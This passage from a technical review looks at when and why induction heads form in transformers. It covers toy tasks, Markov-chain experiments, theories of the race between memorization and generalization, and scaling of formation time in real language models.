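Reddy's measurements in the full network are correlations, and his reduced network might leave out something that slows learning in the full one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during the training of ordinary two-layer attention-only transformers. They also used Omniglot, but assigned new labels in every sequence, so memorizing a character's label did not help. Each sequence had two image-label pairs and a query. With 50 classes of one image each and five labels, there were 2,450 ordered pairs of classes, 16 ordered pairs of labels (excluding those held out for testing) and two possible queries, which made 78,400 training sequences.

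The loss first stayed near $\log 2 = 0.69$ while the network guessed between the two labels in the context. After the phase change, accuracy reached 99.99%, and the network also handled new characters and new pairs of labels.

To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues clamped activations. They fixed the output of one part of the circuit at its ideal values from the start of training and let the rest learn. This showed how long the rest takes to learn when that part already works. Bietti and colleagues had instead frozen untrained parts to see what could be learned without them. The clamping runs used only one second-layer head.

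| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 updates |
| attention to the preceding token | everything else | similar |
| whole first layer | matching and copying | sharper phase change, about 75,000 updates |
| copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 updates |
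| first layer and copying | matching | nearly exponential decrease |
| first layer and matching | copying | exponential decrease |

The results suggest that three parts interact: the first layer, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the attended label to the output. Researchers had previously paid little attention to copying because it seemed easy.

A toy model shows how the interaction can make a whole circuit slow to learn even when each part is quick to learn by itself. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-xyz)^2$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ all start at 0.01. The gradient for each number contains the product of the other two, so at first all three hardly move. They reach 0.5 after about 98 units of time. If one number is clamped at 1, the other two take only 4.1 units, and if two are clamped, the last takes 0.7 and has no plateau. Singh and colleagues use vectors instead of single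 numbers, but the curves have the same shapes.

Supplying perfect attention to the preceding token probably changed so little partly because the sequences were very short. With even attention, the first label already gives half its weight to the item before it, and the second gives a quarter. In a context of hundreds of tokens, this weight would be much smaller, so clamping the attention pattern would probably help more. The network also still had to learn to write the copied item into the residual stream in a form the second layer could use.

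Singh and colleagues then varied the data and found that adding either classes or labels delayed the phase change. Clamping the other parts of the circuit showed that more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Training curves for the whole circuit, or for the complete second-layer head, didn't reveal this difference.

Reddy's formula does not capture how the number of labels affects learning. With two pairs in the context, it gives $g$ an initial slope of 0.12 for five labels and 0.19 for 50, so learning should start slightly faster with more labels. But the formula uses one number for all labels, while a real network has to learn each label separately, and each occurs less often when there are more of them. The formula is more reliable for the order of the steps than for how their duration depends on the data.

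The full network also had more induction heads than it needed. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest one alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. Each head could learn the task on its own, but took longer. Experiments that remove one head at a time can therefore underestimate what each head contributes.

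### How long it takes to learn sparse attention

An induction head is an example of sparse attention, in which a few tokens get most of the weight. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) argues that such patterns are slow to start forming because attention is initially spread over the whole context, so the useful tokens hardly affect the prediction.

Their theory uses a task without an induction head. The input is a list of $T$ random vectors with $D$ numbers each, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has to learn this function and to attend to the last vector. Let $w$ be its progress on the function and $a$ the last vector's lead in attention score. Near the start,

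$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{T\sqrt D}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt D}.$$

At first, $w$ grows slowly and $a$ doesn't grow. As $w$ grows, attending to the right vector becomes useful, and this speeds up the growth of $w$. The plateau lasts for a time proportional to $T\sqrt D$, up to a logarithmic factor.

The theory also predicts that repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant vector occurs $B$ times in the context, it gets $B$ times as much attention at the start of training, and the plateau is $B$ times shorter. Repetition can also occur across sequences, when the same fixed vector is the relevant one with probability $p$. The model quickly learns the right output for this vector, which makes it attend to the correct position, and the better attention helps it learn the rest of the function. The plateau then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{p^2D + (1-p)^2}$, which is about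 4 for $D = 64$ and $p = 0.5$.

Standard transformers on a more realistic version of the task had similar curves but different exponents. With the Adam optimizer, the plateau grew as $T^{0.80}D^{1.29}$. Stochastic gradient descent made the plateau longer and more sensitive to the task's difficulty. The formation times in Gibson and colleagues' work also depended on the optimizer.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained small transformers with MLPs and layer normalization on associative recall. The context lists $N_{\text{pairs}}$ pairs of tokens, and the network has to give the partner of a query token. The time until accuracy reached 5% closely followed

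$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\, N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.982, so it accounts for about 98% of the variation. Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it 4.8 times as long. The paper's caption says that only settings with more pairs than tokens are included, but since the aim was to avoid repeated queries, the authors probably meant the reverse.

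The large exponent for pairs is close to the exponent of 2 in the item-label theory, where two small attention shares multiply. Zucchet and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the network has to learn two sparse attention patterns together. The network did learn both at the same time, in a single phase change. But with fewer than 20 pairs, choosing one of the partners at random already exceeds the 5% threshold. If the fit includes such short contexts, the times measured for them partly reflect the earlier guessing phase, which could make the exponent too large.

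Repeating the query's pair in the context made the phase change happen up to four times sooner. Choosing the query more often from the same two tokens made it happen up to twice as soon. Both figures are for test data without repetition, so the speed-up isn't just better performance on repeated examples. But too much repetition led to solutions that didn't generalize. For example, if the query's pair occurs several times, the network can predict the most frequent partner. With a lot of repetition, accuracy on the test data began to rise only late in training.

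### Shortcuts based on position

A lack of variety can also lead to the wrong solution, such as the positional shortcut in Kawata and colleagues' trigger task. A wide range of lengths isn't always the best way to prevent this, because short sequences count most in their measure of diversity. Suppose there are five triggers and no length may account for more than a fifth of the weighted total. (The proof determines this threshold only up to a constant.) If all lengths in the range are equally likely, a range starting at 1 has to extend to 83, but a range of 5 to 12 is enough. Since the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, Kawata and colleagues also calculated which distribution requires the least computation. It uses only lengths 1 to 5, with probabilities proportional to the length.

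They recognized the shortcut by its errors on sequences with unequal runs. Their theory predicts that the network will copy either the middle token or the one at the position where the shortest training sequences had the answer. Predicting which wrong token the network chooses is a much more specific test than checking for low accuracy, which could have many causes. Both errors became less frequent as the maximum training length increased, and also in three-layer transformers trained with AdamW as that length increased.

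### Effects that depend on the task

Burstiness had the most consistent effect. It favored in-context over in-weights learning in experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Reddy, and it made the phase change happen earlier in the recall task, where only the context could help the model answer. This agrees with Musat and colleagues' theorem that more occurrences of the relevant pair give the induction head a larger gradient. Bietti and colleagues' finding that fewer triggers slow learning is also consistent with this.

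More classes favored in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' task but delayed it in Singh and colleagues'. The results differ because only Chan and colleagues' task could also be solved by memorizing the labels. More classes can make both solutions harder to learn, but if they slow memorization more, the induction head forms before the network has memorized the labels. When memorization isn't an option, more classes only delay the induction head, as the larger vocabulary did in the recall task. Chan and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a large vocabulary makes induction heads form earlier in language models.

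The benefit of guessing from the context also varies. Guessing produced a visible early phase in the tasks of Reddy and of Singh and colleagues because the context contained only some of the labels. Edelman and colleagues' networks instead went through a unigram phase, which depends on unequal token frequencies. Both phases are partial in-context solutions, but Reddy's seems to help the induction head form, whereas adding unigram-only chains delayed its formation. Whether an early solution helps may depend on whether it trains a part that the final circuit needs, such as the output in Reddy's network. Zucchet and colleagues found sharp phase changes only when the sequences were long enough or the vocabulary was large enough.

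### What item-label tasks leave out

In these classification and recall tasks, the network usually makes one scored prediction per sequence, and that prediction has a single correct answer. A language model predicts every token, including those after short contexts, where the gradients for an induction head are much larger. Copying one label also doesn't require the network to weigh several successors of the same token, as text and the Markov-chain task do.

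Items and labels also have separate roles and often alternate, so a network can learn to attend to labels in general, whereas in text the same token can be the successor of one token and the query for the next. When Chan and colleagues' networks could use either their weights or the context, both gave the same answer because labels were fixed. In text the two often disagree, and a language model has to learn when to prefer each. Chan and colleagues left next-token prediction to future work.

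The slow first step in Reddy's model may not be needed in language models either. Some of them use the same vectors for input and output tokens (weight tying). Reddy points out that this could align the outputs with the labels from the beginning, so $g$ wouldn't have to grow first. Even without weight tying, a language model uses its output vectors for every prediction, so it would learn them anyway.

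## Experiments with a limited set of Markov chains

The Markov-chain task described so far rules out memorization, and the classification tasks that allowed it usually scored only one prediction per sequence. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used a task that allows memorization and scores predictions at every position. They drew $K$ transition matrices once, before training, and generated each training sequence from one of them, chosen at random. Sequences almost never repeat, but each chain generates many of them, so a network can store the $K$ matrices in its weights and use the context only to work out which one applies. Raising $K$, the data diversity, makes memorization harder.

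### Four predictors

The in-context unigram and bigram predictors still work, and they do equally well on chains that never occurred in training. Two other predictors use the stored chains. For each chain $k$, they calculate a weight $w_k$, the probability that this chain produced the context. They then average the stored probabilities for what follows the current token $x_n$:

$$\hat p(j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, P^{(k)}_{x_n j}.$$

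The unigram memorizer identifies the chain by its token frequencies and the bigram memorizer by its transitions:

$$w_k^{\text{uni}} \propto \prod_{i} \pi^{(k)}_{x_i}, \qquad w_k^{\text{bi}} \propto \pi^{(k)}_{x_1}\prod_{i \ge 2} P^{(k)}_{x_{i-1}x_i}.$$

Suppose a network has stored two chains. One is the 40/60 chain from the first section, in which 2 follows 1 with probability 3/4. In the other, 2 follows 1 with probability 3/8 and 1 follows 2 with probability 1/4. Both chains spend 40% of their time in state 1, so the unigram memorizer, which uses only token frequencies, gives each a weight of 1/2. But the transitions in the nine-token sequence 1 2 1 1 2 1 2 2 1 are about 17 times as likely under the first chain, so the bigram memorizer gives it a weight of 94%.

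| Predictor | Estimated from the context | Probability that 2 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| In-context unigram, smoothed | token frequencies | 0.45 |
| In-context bigram, smoothed | transition frequencies | 0.67 |
| Unigram memorizer | which stored chain, from token frequencies | 0.56 |
| Bigram memorizer | which stored chain, from transitions | 0.73 |

Both memorizers mix in-context and in-weights learning, since the context identifies the chain and the weights supply its probabilities.

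On the training chains, the bigram memorizer is the best possible predictor, and its advantage is greatest in short contexts. Gibson and colleagues found that, with 128 chains of ten states, its loss approaches its final level after about 100 tokens. The in-context bigram predictor has to estimate 90 free probabilities instead of choosing among 128 chains, so it becomes comparable only after about 10,000 tokens. The unigram memorizer needs about 1,000 tokens, and its loss increases with $K$ because the chains become harder to tell apart. Both memorizers do badly on new chains because they can only combine probabilities from the training chains.

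### The phase diagram

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 ten-state chains and used two tests to see which predictor each network resembled. The first test shuffled the context, which preserves the token frequencies but destroys the transitions. Shuffling changes the predictions much more if the network uses bigrams. The second test gave the network sequences from a new chain and compared the transition matrix implied by its predictions with the training matrices and with an equally large set of random ones. If the implied matrix was closer to the training set, the network was relying on stored chains.

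Plotted against training time and $K$, the results formed four regions, one for each predictor. Park and colleagues call these regions algorithmic phases. Gibson and colleagues reproduced the phase diagram in two-layer transformers with an MLP in each layer, 64-dimensional embeddings and sequences of 256 tokens. They trained for up to a million updates and estimated where the boundaries lie:

| Number of chains | Predictors that the network resembles, in order |
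|---|---|
| below about 94 | in-context unigram, unigram memorizer, bigram memorizer |
| about 94 to 7,000 | in-context unigram, in-context bigram, bigram memorizer |
| above about 7,000 | in-context unigram, in-context bigram |

The model switches abruptly from the in-context unigram to the in-context bigram predictor, while the bigram memorizer takes over gradually. Above the first threshold, the time the induction head takes to form doesn't depend on $K$. A theory that assumes unlimited chains can therefore describe this phase change even when the number of chains is finite.

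The order of the phases depends on the setup. With 128 chains and learned position embeddings, Park and colleagues' network resembled the unigram memorizer long before it resembled either bigram predictor. With only two states, the chains were so easy to memorize that the in-context bigram phase almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. When each token also encoded the latest transition, so that the network could count transitions without a previous-token head, the unigram memorizer phase disappeared.

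Near the boundaries, networks mix the predictors. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four predictors to a network's outputs on the training chains, and the fit was almost perfect. The same weights predicted how the network's performance on new chains would change during training, including a late decline. This is a good test of the description, since the fit used no data from new chains. But it covers only outputs, and a single mechanism could produce outputs that look like a mixture.

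### How the network memorizes chains

To identify the mechanisms, Gibson and colleagues traced the connections inside their networks, treating the effect of each attention layer or MLP on each later component as a separate connection. They recorded the vectors passing along every connection for 512 sequences, then replaced the vectors on one connection at a time with their average over the sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They selected the connections with the largest effects, cut all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked, and made small corrections.

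In the in-context unigram phase, the first attention layer averages the whole context, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction. The unigram memorizer uses the same average, but combines it with the current token and needs both MLPs to retrieve the stored probabilities. The two bigram circuits both begin with a previous-token head:

| Component | Induction circuit | Memorizing circuit |
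|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | attends to the preceding token | attends to the preceding token |
| First MLP | not essential | gives each pair of neighbouring tokens its own vector |
| Second attention layer | attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token | averages the pair vectors over the whole sequence |
| Second MLP | not essential | turns the average and the current token into a prediction |

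If $\lambda$ is the vector for a pair and $\psi$ is the function that the second MLP computes, the memorizing circuit is

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n \sum_{i \le n} \lambda(x_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad \hat p_n = \psi(x_n, \varphi_n).$$

Gibson and colleagues call the average $\varphi_n$ a task vector, because it represents the chain that produced the sequence.

The first MLP is essential here because $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. For example, in both of the repeating patterns 1 2 1 2 and 1 1 2 2, half of all pairs begin with a 1 and half end with a 1. If $\lambda$ added a vector for the first token to a vector for the second, long sequences of either pattern would have the same average, even though a 1 is followed by a 2 every time in the first pattern and only half the time in the second. An MLP can give the pairs 11, 12, 21 and 22 four unrelated vectors, so that their average records how common each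 pair is. The second attention layer is needed to form this average, which fits the finding that one-layer networks reached neither bigram phase.

Gibson and colleagues tested the role of the task vector by patching, or inserting activations from one run of a network into another. They took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from chain A, and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then inserted this output while the network processed a sequence from chain B. The network now used chain A's transition probabilities to predict what follows the current token in the chain B sequence. If that token was a 3, for instance, the network predicted what follows a 3 in chain A. The task vector therefore determines which chain's transition probabilities the network uses, while the current token reaches the second MLP separately. Patching the first attention layer had a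 similar effect on the unigram memorizer.

A task vector could encode either which stored chain is likely or how often each transition has occurred. For small enough $K$, linear decoders trained on the vectors recovered the chain's identity well, but they recovered transition frequencies no better than they would from vectors optimized only to identify chains. So the trained networks seem to use the vector as a label for a stored chain.

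The same circuit can also generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network with only pair vectors, an average and a decoding MLP. When they trained it on enough chains, with a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more (one for each possible pair of ten states), it came close to the in-context bigram predictor on new chains. This network had no induction head, so good predictions on new chains aren't enough to show that a model has one.

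### A race between circuits

Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains eventually memorize them, so a lack of capacity can't be what separates the first two rows of the phase diagram. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities that the induction circuit and the memorizing circuit give to the actual next token, and let the network's prediction be

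$$\hat p = \vartheta\, p_a + (1-\vartheta)\, p_b .$$

The gradient for $\vartheta$ is proportional to $p_a - p_b$, so training shifts weight to the circuit that currently predicts better. The gradient for the induction circuit is multiplied by $\vartheta$, and the gradient for the memorizing circuit by $1-\vartheta$. A circuit that gets ahead therefore slows the other's learning, even if the other would predict better after more training. Memorization takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time regardless of their number, so above some value of $K$ the induction head forms first.

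Near the threshold, small differences between runs should determine whether a network forms an induction head early. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds on the same 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, others still had none after 50,000 updates, and few fell in between.

They also changed how quickly each circuit was learned. First, they reduced the gradient for attention to the preceding token to a tenth of its normal size, without changing what the network computes from a given set of weights. This roughly doubled the threshold. Second, they gave the second MLP a trained vector that identified the true chain, so the network no longer had to infer it from the context. This raised the threshold about tenfold.

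The first intervention is the better test because it changes neither the data nor the solutions available to the network. It also doesn't affect the main competing solution, the unigram memorizer, which doesn't need a previous-token head. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorization but also makes it more accurate, especially early in a sequence, when the context contains little evidence about the chain. The tenfold increase may therefore partly reflect more accurate memorization rather than faster learning.

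Park and colleagues found that larger networks also need more chains. When they made the embeddings four times as wide, the in-context bigram phase required 16 times as many. They concluded that a wider network memorizes faster, since it can still form an induction head.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, analyzed the race between memorization and generalization mathematically for a simpler task. The training data consist of $K$ items with fixed labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. Each sequence contains $N$ item-label pairs and then repeats one of the items as a query. Each item shares a token with its label, so one attention layer can find and copy the right label without a previous-token head. Their simplified model adds the output of this attention layer to the output of an MLP that memorizes the labels.

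Let $c(t)$ be the average probability that the MLP, by itself, gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes. Early in training, the attention layer learns at a rate proportional to $c(t)/N$, so it slows down as the MLP memorizes. The total

$$I_K = 2\int_0^\infty c(t)\,dt$$

measures how much the attention layer can learn before the MLP has memorized everything. Learning to copy requires a total proportional to $N$. If $I_K$ is smaller than this, the network never learns to use the context.

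Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately and found that $I_K$ grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The threshold should therefore be proportional to $N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$, so doubling the context length raises it about 2.7-fold. The measured exponent in one-layer transformers was 1.41. This strongly supports the race explanation in that task, because the predicted exponent came from MLPs that received no context. $I_K$ was finite for every $K$ they tested, from 500 to 50,000, which means the MLPs could memorize all the labels. For contexts of 100 pairs, the threshold is about 10,000 items, which is within this range, so limited capacity did not cause it.

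### Temporary generalization and the second threshold

Between the two thresholds, the network forms an induction head first, then gradually shifts towards the bigram memorizer, which has a lower loss on the training chains. As it shifts, it loses its ability to predict new chains. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar decline in classification tasks after long training.

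The two bigram circuits compete, but they also share the previous-token head. A network that switches from one circuit to the other can keep this head and only has to change what follows it. Forming an induction head might therefore help a network memorize later, although Gibson and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

To estimate the second threshold, Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the in-context bigram predictor, which requires some memorization. This time increased steeply with $K$, and fitting a curve proportional to $(K_2-K)^{-2}$ gave a threshold $K_2$ of about 7,000 chains. They also counted the chains each network had memorized, defined as those on which its loss was more than 0.001 below the in-context bigram predictor's. Networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorized only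 some of them, and extrapolating the decline in the memorized share gave zero at about 5,000 chains. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they come from different measurements and agree fairly well.

Gibson and colleagues explain the second threshold by limited capacity. This is plausible because a ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 1,000 chains have roughly as many free probabilities as the network has weights (about 91,000). In the simplified network, adding a layer to the MLP that encodes pairs hardly changed the corresponding threshold, while removing a layer from the decoding MLP reduced it about tenfold. The threshold also rose steeply with the size of the task vector. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving thousands of different transition matrices, not telling the chains apart. But these runs had a limited number of updates, so a smaller decoder might also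 have failed because it learned too slowly.

In Nguyen and Reddy's task, generalization is temporary for a different reason. Copying and memorizing can both bring the loss to zero, so memorization has no lasting advantage. They observed a decline only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was stronger for the attention layer than for the MLP. If $w$ is the strength of copying and $\rho$ the strength of the penalty, the loss after the network has learned to copy is about

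$$L \approx m\, e^{-w} + \frac{\rho}{2}\, w^2,$$

where $m$ is 1 before the MLP has memorized anything and falls towards zero. The best $w$ satisfies $w e^{w} = m/\rho$. For $\rho = 0.001$, it is about 5.2 when $m = 1$ but only 0.6 when $m = 0.001$. As memorization makes copying unnecessary, the penalty removes it. The factor $e^{-w}$ also shows why this takes so long, since successful copying leaves little gradient for memorization. With Markov chains, the bigram memorizer predicts better from any limited context, so generalization could be temporary even without a penalty.

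### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, account for the same pattern without describing any circuits. They borrow an approach from cognitive science, called rational analysis, that explains behaviour as the best response to data under limited resources. In their model, training weighs the evidence for two hypotheses, a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. After $t$ updates on $K$ tasks, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

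$$\eta(t,K) = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(K) - \Delta C(K),$$

where $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss and $\Delta C$ is its additional complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and raise the result to a fitted power before taking the difference. The exponent $\alpha$ comes from the assumption that the loss falls as a power of training time, which makes evidence accumulate more and more slowly. The network's output should then be an average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorizing.

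Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler, generalizing predictor. The loss term grows with time and eventually favours memorizing, at

$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C(K)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(K)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

More tasks make the memorizing predictor more complex, so generalization lasts longer. Because the exponent is greater than 1, $t^*$ grows faster than the ratio of complexity to loss advantage. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1/2, doubling the ratio would quadruple $t^*$.

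Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on drawing balls from urns, linear regression and item-label classification. With three fitted constants, it predicted the networks' outputs closely across values of $t$ and $K$, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression. The time until memorization took over also grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as predicted. They did not test Markov chains, which would require four predictors instead of two, though they expect the extension to be straightforward.

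### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that more chains favour generalization and that larger networks memorize more. The race account attributes the effect of size to faster memorization, and the trade-off account attributes it to a smaller penalty for complexity. To distinguish them, an experiment has to change how fast the network learns a circuit without changing the circuit's final loss or complexity. Reducing the gradient for previous-token attention does this. With the same constants, the trade-off formula predicts no change in the threshold, whereas the race account predicts the increase that Gibson and colleagues found. One could refit the constants so that the formula penalizes slower learning, but it would then describe the result without having predicted it.

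The accounts also make different predictions for runs that differ only in random seed. The trade-off formula gives every run the same mixture of predictors, while the race account predicts that runs near the first threshold will split into two groups, as Gibson and colleagues found for Markov chains and Nguyen and Reddy found for item-label pairs. Below that threshold, the formula suggests that the simpler in-context bigram predictor should appear before memorization, at least briefly, but no induction head formed in Gibson and colleagues' networks. This is weaker evidence against the formula, because Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only after an initial period of training, and the even simpler unigram predictor did appear first.

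The trade-off fits the later, gradual change better. During this change, networks produce mixtures of the two predictors, and the formula relates the timing to quantities that can be calculated without looking inside the network. The race explains why memorization is slow at this stage, but it doesn't yet provide a comparable formula for Markov chains.

Even for very large $K$, the formula predicts that memorization eventually takes over whenever the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss. With a capacity limit, the network would never memorize above a certain $K$, even if an ideal memorizer still had an advantage. The two predictions are hard to tell apart because a very long wait looks the same as an infinite one. The most informative runs would have slightly fewer than 7,000 chains, where a capacity limit implies that the time to memorization rises without bound, while the formula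 predicts a steady increase.

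## Observations of real language models

Most of what a language model learns is unrelated to copying, so we have to check explanations drawn from the small models against transformers trained on ordinary text.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run each. Two series of small models, with and without MLPs, had one to six layers, and a series of full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the average loss at the 500th token from the average loss at the 50th. This score was below 0.15 early in training and rose to about 0.4 over a short window. At a score of 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, except in one-layer models, which had neither the heads nor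 the sharp rise.

The loss curve had a small bump at the same time. In the Markov-chain task, by contrast, the loss hardly falls for most of training and then drops. A language model has so much else to learn that its loss is already falling before the phase change, and it only falls faster during the bump. The change is clearer for individual tokens. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" after it had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". An induction head would cause both changes.

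For the larger models, it is hard to tell how abrupt the change was. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 updates, but they saved the full-scale models only about 15 times, mostly at doublings of the number of updates. One snapshot was at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at roughly twice that, so a gradual change over that interval would look the same as a sudden jump.

After the phase change, the score stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The score can miss differences in how well models learn from context, because it only compares positions 50 and 500. The larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, they improved by about the same amount as the small models, but from a lower loss, where further improvement is probably harder. Other mechanisms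 could therefore have developed later in training without changing the score.

### Causal and correlational evidence

Olsson and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention, both most informative for small models. In the first, they removed attention heads one at a time from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but their exact share is less certain because attention layers and MLPs interact. They did not run these ablations on the full-scale models.

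In the second intervention, they changed the architecture before training. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the preceding position:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a trained number and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. A query for A can now match the key at B directly, without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

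The result agrees with the theory of the unigram plateau, in which matching helps little until the first layer favours the preceding token. It also weakens a competing explanation considered by Olsson and colleagues, that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. A one-layer model's in-context learning improved just as sharply, even though it has no attention layers to combine.

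This alternative is harder to exclude in large models, which have room for many more circuits. There is some evidence that other things change at the same time. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) tracked induction heads and heads that link words to their grammatical parents, and measured how well the models' predictions explained human reading times. In three of four sets of reading data, the fit was best around the time the specialized heads emerged, then got worse or stopped improving. But the fit began to decline at the same time in one-layer and two-layer models, so induction heads can't be the only cause of the decline.

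### When induction heads form

Studies report different numbers of training tokens before induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues found them after a few billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox saw them form at about 2 billion tokens in the public Pythia models, but at about 64 million in some GPT-2 models they trained themselves. Much of the difference depends on the number of tokens processed per update.

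In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context length $C$. They gave each model repeated random sequences and measured how strongly its best head attended to the token that an induction head should find. This attention was flat at first during training, then rose steeply and levelled off. They fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the end of the first as the formation time.

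Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads. For the other models, together with six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of updates until formation was approximately

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

For the Pythia models, which used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Model size had no detectable effect, though the confidence interval for a tenfold larger model runs from 26% fewer to 33% more updates. All the models above 350 million parameters used the same batch size and context length, so the formula is largely untested at that scale.

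The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both token counts for each model are the number of updates $U$ multiplied by the same known batch size $B$ and context length $C$. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the 35 models and predicted the updates for the other seven, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still good for a formula with three constants.

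They repeated some settings with three random seeds. The table converts their averages, which appear to be base-10 logarithms, for runs with 16 sequences per update:

| Context length | Updates, measured | Updates, formula | Tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |

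With longer contexts, induction heads formed after fewer updates but more tokens. The reduction in updates shrank as contexts grew. Going from 64 to 256 tokens cut the updates to a third, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 cut them by only 11%, compared with 35% in the formula. The exponent of 0.62 is therefore an average over a curve that flattens. In another set of runs, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads seemed to form later again at the longest lengths, though Aoyama and colleagues are not sure this is systematic.

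These runs also make it less likely that the learning-rate schedule sets the timing. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlapped with the phase change between about 1 and 3 billion. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the learning rate stopped rising after 10 million tokens, before any of the heads in the table had formed.

### The conflict with the theoretical laws

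The theories of joint training predict that induction heads take more updates to form when contexts are longer. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens would multiply the number of updates by 16 under the law in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and by about 2.7 under Gibson and colleagues' law for training at every position. Aoyama and colleagues instead saw the number fall by more than half.

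The theories assume unlimited data at every update, so a longer context can't make their gradients less noisy. In the experiments, a context four times as long also gives four times as many tokens per update. If the batch shrinks as the context grows, so that $B \times C$ stays the same, the fitted formula makes $U$ proportional to $C^{-0.25}$. A fourfold increase in context length would then still reduce the number of updates by about 29%. The number of tokens per update therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

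Aoyama and colleagues suggest that repetition in the text also contributes. In their web text, 17% of the tokens in a 64-token sequence had occurred earlier in that sequence, compared with 46% for 1,024 tokens. In the associative recall task, a longer list adds only distractors, so the delay that Zucchet and colleagues measured there doesn't conflict with these results. But in a Markov chain, the number of matches also grows with the length, and Gibson and colleagues' law still predicts a delay. Their law failed for more sophisticated optimizers, so the choice of optimizer may be the more important difference. A cleaner test would vary a language model's context length while holding the tokens per update and the rate of repetition constant.

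### How much repetition is needed

Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition by two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F

the last four tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10. A again leads to B and E again leads to F, but the second B leads to E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore 2/4.

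To vary these numbers, they generated artificial text from the bigram probabilities of web text and forced tokens and pairs to recur at chosen rates in the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations. Induction heads formed only when both numbers were high enough, and reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 0.1, heads formed if the reliability was at least 0.3. With a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. According to a curve fitted to the results, the best head reaches half of the maximum attention score when

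$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378} .$$

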